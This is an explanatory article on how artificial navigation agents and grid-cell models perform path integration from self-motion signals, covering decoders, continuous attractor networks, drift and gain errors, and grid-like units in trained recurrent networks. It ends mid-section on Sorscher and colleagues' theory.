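# Path integration in navigation agents and its dependence on the agent's own self-motion signals

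## What is path integration, and what tells an agent that it has moved?

Path integration, also called dead reckoning, means estimating one's position by adding up one's own movements from a known start. Desert ants depend on it. After a winding search for food, an ant can head straight back to a nest it can barely see by adding up the stretches it has walked and reversing the sum. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025), in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, split the process into four parts: estimating the direction of each stretch, estimating its length, combining the two into a vector, and adding the vectors into one that leads home. Path integration requires no map or familiar sight, so it works even in a place the traveller has never visited.

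Artificial navigation agents face the same problem. They are neural networks that steer a simulated body through mazes or scanned houses, and most learn by reinforcement learning, in which they are rewarded for reaching a goal. A single view of a corridor rarely shows where the agent is, so many agents carry a memory from step to step, and researchers can often decode the agent's position from that memory. The network may have computed the position by adding up movements, recognised it from the view, or received it directly as an input. The network's inputs determine which of these are possible.

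### The update for heading and position

On flat ground an agent's pose consists of a position (x, y) and a heading θ. Suppose that at step t it turns by Δθ and then moves forward by a distance d. The update is:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \Delta\theta_t$$

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + d_t \cos\theta_t, \qquad y_t = y_{t-1} + d_t \sin\theta_t$$

In path integration, an agent updates its heading by adding each turn, and its position by adding each step along the current heading. If its velocity is already measured along fixed map axes, it doesn't need the heading. *Linking Cellular Mechanisms to Behavior*, a paper on the neural basis of path integration, uses this form, in which position at time T equals the starting position plus the integral of velocity. An animal moving at 10 cm/s along x and 5 cm/s along y for five seconds ends up 50 cm along x and 25 cm along y from where it began. An agent that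 knows only its forward speed has to keep track of its heading as well.

The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) can move forward 0.25 m, turn left 10°, turn right 10°, or stop. In this worked example, one such agent starts at (0, 0) facing along the x axis.

1. Four forward steps bring it to (1, 0).
2. Nine left turns change its heading from 0° to 90° and leave its position alone.
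3. Four more forward steps bring it to (1, 1).

Suppose the agent fails to count one of the nine turns. It takes its heading to be 80° and adds the last metre in that direction, which gives (1.17, 0.98), an error of about 0.17 m. In the task Wijmans and colleagues used, the agent must stop within 0.2 m of the goal, so one missed turn uses up most of the tolerance after one metre. After ten metres on the same heading, the error would be 1.7 m. A missed forward step is less harmful because the error stays at 0.25 m however far the agent then walks.

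Small movement errors add up, so the position error grows, and this growth is called drift. In humans and animals, the random part of the error grows with the square root of the distance and duration of travel, according to *Combination and competition between path integration and landmark navigation*, and systematic biases add to it. Path integration cannot remove these errors by itself, so the traveller needs landmark correction, which means sensing something in the surroundings whose position it knows.

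### Signals about movement and signals about the surroundings

Research on animals calls cues that arise from the animal's own movement idiothetic and cues that come from the environment allothetic. As examples of idiothetic cues, *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates* lists proprioception (the sense of where one's body parts are) and efference copy (an internal copy of the motor system's commands). The closest thing to an efference copy in an artificial agent is the previous-action input, which feeds the action the agent took at the last step back into the network.

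The two classes are not as distinct as their names suggest. Optic flow, the sliding of the image across the eye during movement, reaches the animal through vision but carries information about its own motion. That information is ambiguous. Egelhaaf and Lindemann point out that the strength of the flow depends on the ratio of speed to the distance of the objects in view, so slow flight past a near wall can look like fast flight past a far one. Ants use outside cues for path integration, taking their heading largely from the sun and the polarised light of the sky. It therefore seems best to classify a signal by the information it gives the agent. From here on, a self-motion signal is any input that gives the agent information about how it has just moved.

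### How an artificial agent learns that it has moved

There are five common channels, and they leave very different amounts of work to the network.

| Channel | What arrives at each step | What the network still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Speed and rate of turning | Integrate, and track heading if the velocity is relative to the body |
| Previous action | The last command | Learn what each command does to the body, then integrate |
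| Per-step displacement | Change in position and heading since the last step | Add up the changes |
| GPS+Compass sensor | Position and heading relative to the start of the episode | No integration |
| Successive views | Images before and after the step | Estimate the movement from the images, then integrate, unless a separate module does both |

In *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, a 2026 study of a simulated rat, the network receives an encoded starting position and then only a sequence of velocities, from which it has to produce the positions. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, also gave their agent its velocity, as six numbers relative to its own body, along with a camera image, the previous action and the previous reward. Several of their agent's actions are accelerations, so the last action alone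 does not determine how far the body moved. A network relying only on actions would have to integrate twice, from acceleration to velocity and from velocity to position.

In a simulator with fixed step sizes, an agent can estimate its displacement from its previous action. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, tested this with a lookup table that turned every "forward" into 0.25 m and every turn into 10°. Without motor noise, the table is wrong only when the agent bumps into something, but those collisions were enough to make the agent navigate much worse. They measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which runs from 0 to 1 and weights each successful episode by the efficiency of its route. An agent with a perfect GPS+Compass sensor scored 0.866, and the agent with the table scored 0.303. A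 third agent, which estimated each movement from two successive depth images, scored 0.508, presumably because the images show when a forward command has failed to move the body.

Datta and colleagues also trained an agent without any position estimate. It still received its previous action and the images, so in principle it could have learned to integrate, but its SPL was 0.096. It got close to the goal but stopped in the wrong place, so it did better on a softer measure that gives credit for ending up nearby, scoring 0.726 against 0.865 for the agent with the perfect sensor. It was trained for only 60 million frames, whereas earlier work had used billions. The result shows that a network can have a usable self-motion signal without learning to integrate it precisely, but it doesn't show what longer training would do.

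In the agent with the image module, the policy network did not integrate the movements either. The module's estimate of each movement was used to update the goal's coordinates relative to the agent, and the policy network received the updated coordinates. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (2021) and *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) describe the same arrangement. In this technique, called visual odometry, the system as a whole performs path integration, so the technique provides little information about the recurrent network inside it.

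The GPS+Compass sensor needs the most care because its readings can be mistaken for a sense of movement. Wijmans and colleagues describe their agents as blind, with sensing limited to "egomotion", the change in position and heading from one step to the next. But the simulator adds up those changes and gives the network the agent's current position and heading relative to the start. The best-known blind agent therefore does not have to integrate its movements to know where it is, though it may use its memory for much else.

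### The recurrent agent

Most of these agents share one scheme:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

Here o_t is the observation at step t, including any velocity or position reading, and a_{t-1} is the previous action. The hidden state h_t is the network's memory within an episode, a vector that it carries from one step to the next. F is the recurrent network, often an LSTM, that updates this vector. The policy π takes h_t as input and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A hidden state is useful because an agent that sees only part of its situation needs the whole history of observations and actions to act optimally, and that history is too large to store in full (*Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control*, 2021).

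The update for heading and position has the same form, with the pose in place of h_t. A recurrent network could therefore perform path integration, although the equation does not guarantee that it will.

Not every agent receives the third input, the previous action a_{t-1}. The network in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024) receives only the colour and distance of the wall along twelve lines of sight, with neither velocity nor previous action. Published equations can also omit an input that the network does receive. Wijmans and colleagues leave the previous action out of the equation in their main text but list it among the network's inputs in their appendix.

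### Reading position from the hidden state

A position decoder is a separate model that researchers train to read the agent's position from its hidden state. They run the trained agent, record each hidden state with the true position from the simulator, fit the decoder on part of the data and test it on the rest. The simplest decoder is linear. It estimates the position as W h_t + b, and training sets only W and b. The agent's weights stay fixed, so the decoder can find only position information that the hidden state already contains.

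The score for decoding an agent's position depends on whether the decoder outputs coordinates or one of a fixed set of locations. Mirowski and colleagues divided their mazes into 50, 77 or 135 locations and counted how often a linear classifier predicted the right one. When the decoder outputs coordinates, the score is the distance between the predicted and true positions. Wijmans and colleagues, whose agent already received its current position as an input, decoded its position up to 256 steps earlier and divided the error by the distance between that position and the current one.

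An agent can score well on position decoding without path integration. In a small maze with a fixed layout and goal, Mirowski and colleagues decoded the right location 64.3% of the time from an agent with no memory. Without memory, the agent cannot have added up its movements, so it must have recognised places from the current image. Evidence for path integration therefore has to come from a setting where the current observation does not reveal the agent's position.

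Decoding information from an agent's activity also cannot show that the agent uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of such decoders in language research, raises this as the central question about the method, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that information can be left over from earlier processing and never reach a later computation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image-recognition networks trained to count objects. A decoder could read the count from parts of the final layer, although swapping in activity from another image there no longer changed the network's answer. In a middle layer, the same kind of swap changed the answer even though the decoder recovered little.

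Results from navigation agents also hint that an agent whose position can be decoded more accurately doesn't necessarily navigate better. In a maze shaped like the letter I, with nearly identical arms, a plain LSTM agent had a decoding accuracy of 87.8% and scored 203 points. An agent with extra inputs and training tasks had an accuracy of 68.5% and scored 252. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the maze's symmetry allows a symmetric policy, which doesn't depend on exactly which arm the agent is in. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison uses one agent of each type and the two differ in several respects. Testing whether an agent uses the decoded information requires changing the part of the hidden state that the decoder reads and seeing whether the agent goes somewhere else.

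### Four ways of recording an agent

The hidden states given to a decoder can come from several kinds of run, which differ in who chooses the actions and where the inputs come from. The walk from the worked example (four steps forward, nine left turns, four steps forward) can illustrate all of them.

In **on-policy recording**, the agent chooses its own actions while the researcher stores its activations. If it chooses the seventeen actions in the example, each observation follows from the action before it, and the previous-action input matches what the body did.

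In a **prescribed trajectory**, the researcher imposes actions copied from another run, and the simulator computes the observations that follow. For example, an agent that would have gone straight after the fourth step has to turn left, and its view turns with it. Liu and Borisyuk introduced the method and its name because agents change their routes as they learn, so a change in their hidden states may reflect only different views. Copying the actions keeps the routes the same. They measured how far apart the hidden states for two routes were, but did not decode position in these runs. If a network takes its previous action as an input, that input should carry the imposed action.

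In a **full replay**, the network receives every recorded input, including the previous actions, from the recorded initial hidden state, but no body moves. If the same network made the recording, it reproduces all seventeen hidden states, because F has the same arguments at each step, and a decoder must return the same positions. If the replay instead began after the fourth step with the hidden state set to zero, a network that integrates would lose the first metre of the example. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015), which re-used stored sequences for training, compared carrying the hidden state forward from the start of an episode with setting it to zero at some later point.

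In **partial replay**, the network receives recorded observations, but its previous-action or velocity input comes from its own current choices. Suppose that at the ninth turn the agent chooses "forward" instead of turning left as in the recording. The next recorded image still shows the view after a left turn, but the previous-action input is "forward". If the other sixteen choices match the recording, the actions add up to (1.22, 1.23), while the images come from a walk that ended at (1, 1), about 0.32 m away. Whether the decoded position follows the actions, the images or neither depends on the network.

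Partial replay can create this conflict only in a network with a separate self-motion input. Liu and Borisyuk's network has no such input, and together its initial state and the recorded observations determine every later hidden state. Partial and full replay are therefore the same procedure for such a network.

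## How does a recurrent network turn velocity into position?

To integrate velocity, a recurrent network has to keep the position it already holds and change it by the distance just travelled. The smallest network that can do both has two linear units, one for each coordinate:

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + g\,v_t\,\Delta t$$

Here v_t is the velocity along fixed map axes, Δt is the length of a step, w is the weight from each unit to itself, and g is the gain applied to the velocity input. With w = 1 and g = 1, the hidden state equals the displacement from the start. If w is 0.98, only 36% of the stored displacement remains after 50 steps at rest. If g is 0.98, the network keeps the stored displacement at rest but registers each metre travelled as 98 cm.

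In this design, the activity grows without limit as the agent walks away, and w has to be exactly 1. Continuous attractor models, which neuroscientists developed to describe the brain, store position as the location of a pattern of activity across many neurons.

### A pattern that slides across a sheet of neurons

These models are meant to explain grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of rats and other mammals. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Units in artificial networks that respond similarly are called grid-like units. In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2009) asked whether a continuous attractor network could estimate position accurately from velocity and heading alone.

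Their main network has 128 × 128 neurons on a square sheet. Opposite edges connect, so the sheet has the topology of a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and no boundary. Each neuron inhibits a ring of neurons around it, most strongly about seven neurons away, and all neurons receive the same background excitation. As a result, activity gathers into separate blobs about 13 neurons apart in a triangular lattice.

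The inhibition fixes the spacing of the blobs but not their location. Sliding the whole lattice by any amount gives another state that is just as stable. This continuous family of stable states is the attractor, and the lattice's location on the sheet stores the animal's position. The lattice soon re-forms if a disturbance distorts or removes a blob, but nothing pushes it back if a disturbance slides it.

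To make the lattice follow the animal, Burak and Fiete gave every neuron a preferred direction. Each 2 × 2 block of the sheet contains one neuron for north, one for south, one for east and one for west. The preferred direction has two effects:

- The neuron receives more excitation when the rat moves in that direction and less when it moves the opposite way.
- The neuron's ring of inhibition has its centre two neurons away in that direction. Inhibition is weakest in the middle of the ring, so the neuron pushes the pattern towards that side.

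While the rat stands still, the four groups receive equal input and their pushes cancel. When it runs east, the east neurons become more active than the west neurons, and the lattice slides east at a speed proportional to the rat's.

The activity of each neuron follows this equation:

$$\tau\frac{ds_i}{dt} + s_i = f\Big[\sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j + B_i\Big]$$

- s_i is the activity of neuron i.
- τ is the time constant, 10 ms, which sets how fast activity would fade without input.
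- W_ij is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i.
- B_i is the input from outside the sheet.
- f replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values as they are.

The preferred directions enter through the weights and the outside input:

$$W_{ij} = W_0(\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_j - l\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{\theta_j}), \qquad B_i = A(\mathbf{x}_i)\,(1 + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{e}}_{\theta_i}\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

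In these formulas, **x**_i is the neuron's place on the sheet, W_0 is the ring of inhibition, **ê** is a unit vector in the neuron's preferred direction, and l is the two-neuron shift. The rat's velocity in metres per second is **v**, and α, about 0.103, sets how strongly velocity affects the input. A is 1 everywhere on a sheet without edges. At 1 m/s due east, the east neurons receive an input of 1.103, the west neurons 0.897, and the other two groups 1. If either l or α is zero, velocity does not move the pattern.

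Burak and Fiete drove the network with velocities recorded from a rat as it ran about 260 m over about 20 minutes. The accumulated movement of the lattice differed from the rat's path by less than 15 cm. Individual neurons fired in a clear grid with a period of about 48 cm. Each time the rat covered that distance, the lattice moved by one spacing and every neuron returned to its earlier activity.

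The small error shows that the lattice moved in proportion to the rat, but a real agent would need more. Burak and Fiete chose the conversion from neurons to centimetres that best matched the rat's true velocity, so a constant error in gain could not show up. They also tracked the lattice continuously and counted its periods outside the network. A decoder given a single snapshot could locate the rat only within one period. The velocity input was free of error and already used fixed axes, so the network did not have to track heading.

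A sheet with edges can integrate as accurately, but it needs careful tuning. In one version, where the input faded too sharply towards the edges, the lattice rotated over time and did not move at all when the rat ran slower than about 10 cm/s. The edges make some positions of the lattice slightly more stable than others, and a weak velocity input cannot push it out of them, which Burak and Fiete call pinning. Irregular weights can also cause pinning, although *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells* (Si, Romani and Tsodyks, 2014) describes a network that integrates robustly even with random changes to its recurrent connections.

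*Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports simultaneous recordings from many hundreds of grid cells in animals. The joint activity of one module, a group of grid cells with the same spacing, lies on a torus, as in the model. Positions on the torus corresponded to the animal's positions in its enclosure. These results support the idea of a two-dimensional attractor in the brain, but they do not show how velocity moves the activity around the torus.

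Burak and Fiete set their weights by hand. Emina and Kropff (2026), in *Prospective Coding and Path Integration Emerge as Equilibrium Solutions*, showed that attractor wiring can also develop through Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. In their network, the bump of activity moves by itself, and a background current that encodes speed makes it move faster or slower. The network integrates accurately in only one direction, so it does not yet match Burak and Fiete's hand-built sheet.

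### Position as a vector and movement as a transformation

The same computation has a more abstract form, which does not depend on sheets or blobs. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position*, represent a position x by a vector v(x) with many components, one for each unit. They represent a movement Δx by a matrix M(Δx) that turns the vector for the old position into the vector for the new one:

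$$v(x + \Delta x) = M(\Delta x)\,v(x)$$

Path integration then consists of multiplying the starting vector by one matrix after another:

$$v(x_T) = M(\Delta x_T)\cdots M(\Delta x_2)\,M(\Delta x_1)\,v(x_0)$$

A decoder compares the result with the vector for each possible position and chooses the position that matches best. The matrix depends on the movement, not its location, so the same matrix for "0.1 m east" works throughout the space.

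A code for position along a line, with a period of 0.5 m, needs only two components:

$$v(x) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(2\pi x/0.5)\\ \sin(2\pi x/0.5)\end{pmatrix}$$

A step of 0.1 m is a fifth of a period, so its matrix rotates the vector by 72°. Two such steps rotate it by 144°, the same as a single step of 0.2 m. After five steps, the agent has moved 0.5 m but the vector is back where it started, so the two positions can't be distinguished from this vector alone. Gao and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by combining several blocks of units with different periods.

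Ordinary recurrent networks, such as Burak and Fiete's model, receive velocity as an extra input rather than using it to select a new weight matrix at each step. In Burak and Fiete's model, the change in the network's state still depends on the movement, because the extra input makes one group of neurons more active, which gives that group's shifted connections more influence.

The matrix equation would hold even if every position had the same vector and every movement had the identity matrix, but the vector would then contain no information about position. Gao and colleagues therefore add the condition that, within each block, the angle between the vectors of two nearby positions must be proportional to the distance between those positions. A larger angle per metre makes the code more resistant to noise, because the vectors of neighbouring positions differ more. It also shortens the period,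 because the vector returns to its starting point sooner.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, built a similar condition into the network itself. Equal movements should cause equal changes in the code, whatever their direction:

$$\|v(x+\Delta x) - v(x)\| \approx s\,\|\Delta x\|$$

The constant s is the scale of the code, and the relation holds for small movements. To enforce it, the network divides each movement by its own sensitivity in that direction:

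$$\overline{\Delta r} = \frac{s\,\Delta r}{\|f(v,\theta)\|}$$

Here Δr is the distance moved, θ is the direction of movement, and f(v, θ) is how much the code would change per unit of distance without the correction. Suppose a step east would change the code twice as much as an equal step north. Conformal normalization halves the eastward input relative to the northward one, so the two steps change the code equally. Xu and colleagues applied this to linear and nonlinear networks. In the nonlinear ones, they also required the code to stay the same at zero velocity, which can make it a continuous attractor.

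Path integration does not require conformal normalization. A decoder could correct for a code that stretches some directions more than others, provided that every movement still leads to the vector for the right position. The advantage of an even code is that a disturbance of a given size causes about the same position error everywhere. Xu and colleagues imposed this property, so their results cannot show that a navigation agent would acquire it through training.

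### Errors in gain

In Burak and Fiete's network, the lattice must move in proportion to the rat's velocity, at the same rate in every direction. If the gain of a one-dimensional code with a period of 0.5 m is 2% too low, the code advances only 9.8 m when the agent walks 10 m in a straight line. That is an error of 0.2 m, or 0.4 of a period.

The effect of this error on the decoded position depends on how the decoder resolves the ambiguity between periods. The table assumes that other information always lets the decoder choose the matching position closest to the true one.

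| Distance walked | Accumulated error | Error in periods | Decoded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.2 m | 0.4 | 0.2 m behind the agent |
| 12.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 | 0.25 m behind or ahead |
| 15 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 | 0.2 m ahead |
| 25 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 | Correct |

The decoded position can therefore look better while the integration error keeps growing. A grid-like unit shows the same effect. When the error reaches half a period, the unit is most active midway between the places where it should be most active, and over a long run the map of its activity blurs.

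A second block of units, with a period of 0.7 m, would help only if its gain matched that of the first block, which has a period of 0.5 m. If both gains are 2% too low, the combined estimate is 9.8 m when the agent is at 10 m. If only the first block's gain is too low, the nearest position consistent with both blocks is 9.3 m. The combined estimate is then wrong by 0.7 m, although neither block has accumulated an error of more than 0.2 m.

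A constant gain error shrinks the whole estimated path by the same factor. The resulting position error depends on the agent's straight-line distance from the start and disappears if the agent returns there, so homing accuracy is a poor test of gain. An agent with this fault could find its way home perfectly and still overshoot a goal 10 m away by slightly more than 0.2 m, because it would walk until its own estimate reached 10 m.

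If the gain varies with speed or direction, the errors may not cancel on the way back. For example, if a rat ran 2 m out at 50 cm/s and walked back at 5 cm/s, the lattice in the network that was pinned below 10 cm/s would move during the outward run but not during the return. The position estimate would then be 2 m from the rat's true position.

### Drift from noise

Noise inside the network moves the stored position even when the agent stands still. Burak and Fiete measured this by switching off the velocity input in versions of their network with randomly spiking neurons. The lattice kept its shape but wandered across the sheet, and its mean squared displacement grew in proportion to time:

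$$\langle \Delta x^2\rangle = D\,t, \qquad D \propto \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{N}$$

N is the number of neurons. CV, the coefficient of variation, measures how irregularly they fire and is the standard deviation of the intervals between spikes divided by their mean. Because the squared displacement grows with time, the typical error grows with the square root of time.

With about 10,000 neurons and a CV of 1, the lattice on the edgeless sheet drifted by half a period in about 400 seconds. By the same rule, it would drift by a quarter of a period in 100 seconds, and a network four times as large would take about 1,600 seconds to drift by half a period. On a sheet with edges, noise also rotates the lattice. Burak and Fiete estimated that this would destroy the grid pattern after about 85 seconds at a CV of 1, or 680 seconds if the neurons fired more regularly, at a CV of about 0.35. For the network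 sizes and noise levels they considered plausible for the brain, accurate integration lasted at most about 1 to 10 minutes, or 10 to 100 m of travel.

These estimates assume accurate velocity signals. Random errors in the input partly average out across the network, but a consistent error carries over fully into the computed position.

Holding an agent still can help separate the causes of drift. A gain error adds no drift while the velocity is zero, but internal noise keeps accumulating. Researchers test many artificial networks without internal noise, so if the stored position drifts at rest in those networks, the cause must be the weights or other inputs, as in the two-unit network whose memory decays.

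### What researchers have found inside trained networks

The hand-built models show that recurrent connections can integrate velocity, but a trained network may do it differently. Burak and Fiete's mechanism depends on conjunctive units, which respond to both grid position and direction of movement. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid cell theory, no one has reported a trained model that path-integrates through conjunctive grid cells of this kind.

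Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, studied how networks trained on path integration compute position from velocity. They grouped the units by where in space each one was active, then pruned the connections between groups to trace how information travelled, and analysed each group's dynamics as an attractor. Velocity went first to band cells, which are active along parallel stripes. Band cells and grid cells then integrated it together, and the grid cells output the location.

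Pruning gives stronger evidence than decoding because it tests what the computation depends on. It can still mislead if removing connections disrupts the rest of the network, for example by changing its overall activity. The networks also learned path integration as an explicit task, so the same pathway may not exist in an agent that learned to navigate from rewards.

A proof by Gao and colleagues suggests why band cells would be suited to this work. It shows that three waves with directions 120° apart approximately satisfy their movement equation and geometric condition for small movements. Each wave forms stripes across the floor, and a movement only shifts the wave's phase. If the stripes are 0.5 m apart and the agent moves 0.1 m along the first wave's direction, the three phases change by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 of a cycle. Each wave integrates the velocity along its own direction, and units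 that combine all three have a hexagonal pattern. Chu and colleagues built a related circuit model in which band cells form one-dimensional attractors that feed the grid cells. The proof shows that this division of work is possible, and the pruning provides the evidence that a trained network uses something like it.

An earlier pruning study, *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells* (Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues, 2023), also found that units resembling band cells were crucial for path integration, while units with high grid scores, a measure of how hexagonal their pattern is, were not. Both studies give band-like units a central role but differ on whether grid cells take part in the integration. This may be partly because they separate the two types of unit differently.

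### Leak and noise in trained integrators

Trained networks also drift, and two studies from 2026 examined how their dynamics affect the error. Both use a leaky update:

$$r_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,r_t + \gamma\,\phi(W r_t + U v_t)$$

The vector r_t is the activity of the units, W is the recurrent weights, U is the velocity input weights, and φ is the activation function. The parameter γ is the step length divided by the time constant. At γ = 1 the update is that of an ordinary recurrent network, and at lower values each unit keeps part of its previous activity. Burak and Fiete's equation has the same form in discrete time, with γ = 0.05 for their 0.5 ms steps. The leak doesn't necessarily make the stored position fade, because the recurrent weights can replace the activity each unit loses.

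*Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* compared leaky and ordinary recurrent networks, each with 4,096 recurrent units, in a simulated box 220 cm wide. In noise-free runs of 20 steps, the average distance between predicted and true positions was 5.05 cm for a leaky network with γ = 0.95 and 5.50 cm for the ordinary one. The paper calls these figures mean squared errors, but its formula averages distances. The difference is less than half a centimetre, and the example plots show only three random trajectories of each length.

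In runs of 50 steps, the leaky network's average error was 4.44 cm, lower than in the shorter runs. If drift were the main source of error, the longer runs should have had larger errors. One possible explanation is that the simulated rat turns and slows down near the walls, so its velocity carries some information about where the walls are. A network trained in the same box could use that information to limit its error, so the test may not measure path integration alone.

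At low noise, the leaky and ordinary networks were about equally accurate, but the ordinary network's error rose faster as the speed input became noisier. Grid scores were highest with γ between 0.90 and 0.95, across noise levels and for both types of noise tested. The leaky network's activity also formed a clearer torus.

The study attributes these benefits to low-pass filtering, which smooths out fast fluctuations. But at γ = 0.95, each unit retains only 5% of its previous activity, and a simple filter with that setting reduces the standard deviation of independent noise by only about 5%. If filtering is the cause, the recurrent connections must amplify fast fluctuations, as the study suggests, so that slight smoothing at each step has a larger effect over time.

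Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, trained a path integrator on speed and heading, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each unit before its activation function. When they varied the noise in testing, the network was most accurate with some noise, but less than in training. Removing the noise reduced the random scatter in its position estimates but increased their systematic error.

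Removing noise after training biases the network's output because the activation function sets negative inputs to zero. A unit whose input averages zero outputs zero without noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises its average output to about 0.04, because only the positive fluctuations pass through. During training, the network's weights adjust to this extra activity, and they stay adjusted when the noise is removed.

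Eckstein and Srinivasan confirmed this mechanism in detail on simpler tasks, where the shifts in activity closely predicted the errors. For path integration, they showed the same pattern of bias but did not trace it through the network. Still, switching off the training noise to get cleaner recordings could shift the position decoded from such a network, even if every velocity input is correct.

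## Why do grid-like units appear, and do they do the integrating?

In Burak and Fiete's hand-built network, the neurons with grid patterns do the integrating. Grid cells are also the cell type that researchers most often link to path integration in animals, according to *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*. Grid-like units in a trained network can therefore look like proof that the network integrates and that it uses these units to do so. Two groups reported such units in 2018, and researchers have since disagreed about what produces them.

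### Two networks trained to track position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 recurrent units to estimate a simulated animal's location from its speed and direction of movement at each step. The direction was relative to fixed axes, so the network did not have to track heading. Training reduced the squared error between the animal's x and y coordinates and the network's two outputs, each a weighted sum of the units' activity. It also penalized large input and output weights and the units' squared activity, a proxy for the energy neurons use. The units also had internal noise.

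The trained network tracked the animal accurately over runs of 500 steps, and some of its units were active at places that formed a lattice. The lattice was rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats have triangular lattices even in square enclosures. Other units were active along a wall or in parallel bands, and most of the rest had stable but irregular patterns. Early in training all the units resembled the wall units, and the lattices appeared later.

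Here too, the velocity input carried some information about the walls, because the simulation drew a new direction whenever a step would have crossed one. Cueva and Wei suggest that this may produce the wall units.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, gave their network the animal's forward speed and the sine and cosine of its turning velocity, so it had to track heading as well. The network had three stages:

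1. An LSTM with 128 units received the velocities. Its starting state came from the animal's true position and heading.
2. A linear layer of 512 units received the LSTM's output. During training, a technique called dropout silenced a random half of these units at every step.
3. The output units had to match the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. Place cells are neurons that are active when an animal is at particular locations, and head-direction cells are active when it faces a particular way.

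Each simulated place cell i had a centre **μ**_i, and its activity at position **x** was:

$$c_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_i\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

The numerator is a round bump of width σ, and the denominator makes the activities of all place cells sum to 1. This normalisation is called a softmax.

After 15 seconds of movement in a box 2.2 m wide, the network's average error was 16 cm, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Banino and colleagues classed 129 of the 512 units in the linear layer (25.2%) as grid-like, and their grid spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm. When they trained the network another 100 times, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared without dropout or a similar constraint, an early sign that path integration alone does not produce them.

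The LSTM does all the integrating, and the grid-like units only re-express the result. These units are in the linear layer, which has no recurrent connections and sends nothing back to the LSTM. Silencing one would therefore change the position that the network outputs but not the LSTM's next state.

### The agent built on Banino's network

Banino and colleagues then made the network part of an agent that searched for goals in simulated mazes. The agent used one LSTM to track position (the grid LSTM) and another to choose actions (the policy LSTM), and the two received different signals.

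| Signal | Grid LSTM | Policy LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Two translational velocities, with noise | Yes | No |
| Sine and cosine of turning velocity, with noise | Yes | No |
| Position and heading estimated from the image | On about 5% of steps | No |
| Features of the current image | No | Yes |
| Previous action and reward | No | Yes |
| Activity of the linear layer, now and at the last visit to the goal | No | Yes |

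The agent's position estimate depended on velocities supplied by the simulator. Only the policy LSTM received the previous action, so the grid LSTM could not use it to infer how the agent had moved.

Banino and colleagues trained a separate image network to predict the activity of the place and head-direction cells. The grid LSTM received this prediction on about one step in twenty. It started each episode from zero, and the simulator moved the agent to a random place whenever it reached the goal, so the predictions had to supply each new starting position. They also corrected the drift from the noisy velocities. After 15 seconds, the agent's average error was 12 cm in an arena 2.5 m wide. Because this error was measured with frequent landmark correction, it does not show how accurate path integration would have been from the velocity signals alone.

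Banino and colleagues kept training the grid LSTM on the correct place and head-direction activity and used reinforcement learning for the policy, so the agent did not learn to track its position from rewards. In mazes with a new layout every episode, this agent averaged 346.5 points, compared with 258.76 for an agent whose policy received the true place-cell and head-direction activity instead. The second agent had perfect information about its location, so the grid agent probably scored higher because its policy could use the grid code more easily.

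To test whether the policy used the code, Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal activity with activity from a random location. The agent went straight to that location and circled it, although no goal was there. They also trained agents while silencing a quarter of the units in the stored goal activity. Average scores were 126.1 when the silenced units were the most grid-like, 152.5 when they were chosen at random, and 151.7 when they were non-grid units with patchy activity.

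These results suggest that the grid-like units help the agent work out the way to a goal. The silencing did not test whether the units do the integrating, because it affected only the memory of the goal and left the grid LSTM intact. The effect of about 17% may understate the units' importance, since the agents could adapt to the missing units throughout training.

### How the training target can produce a grid

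Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and developed it in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They started from a task that all these networks share, in which the hidden units have to produce the place-cell targets through a single layer of weights, with as little activity as possible. They then looked for the patterns of activity across the floor that do this best.

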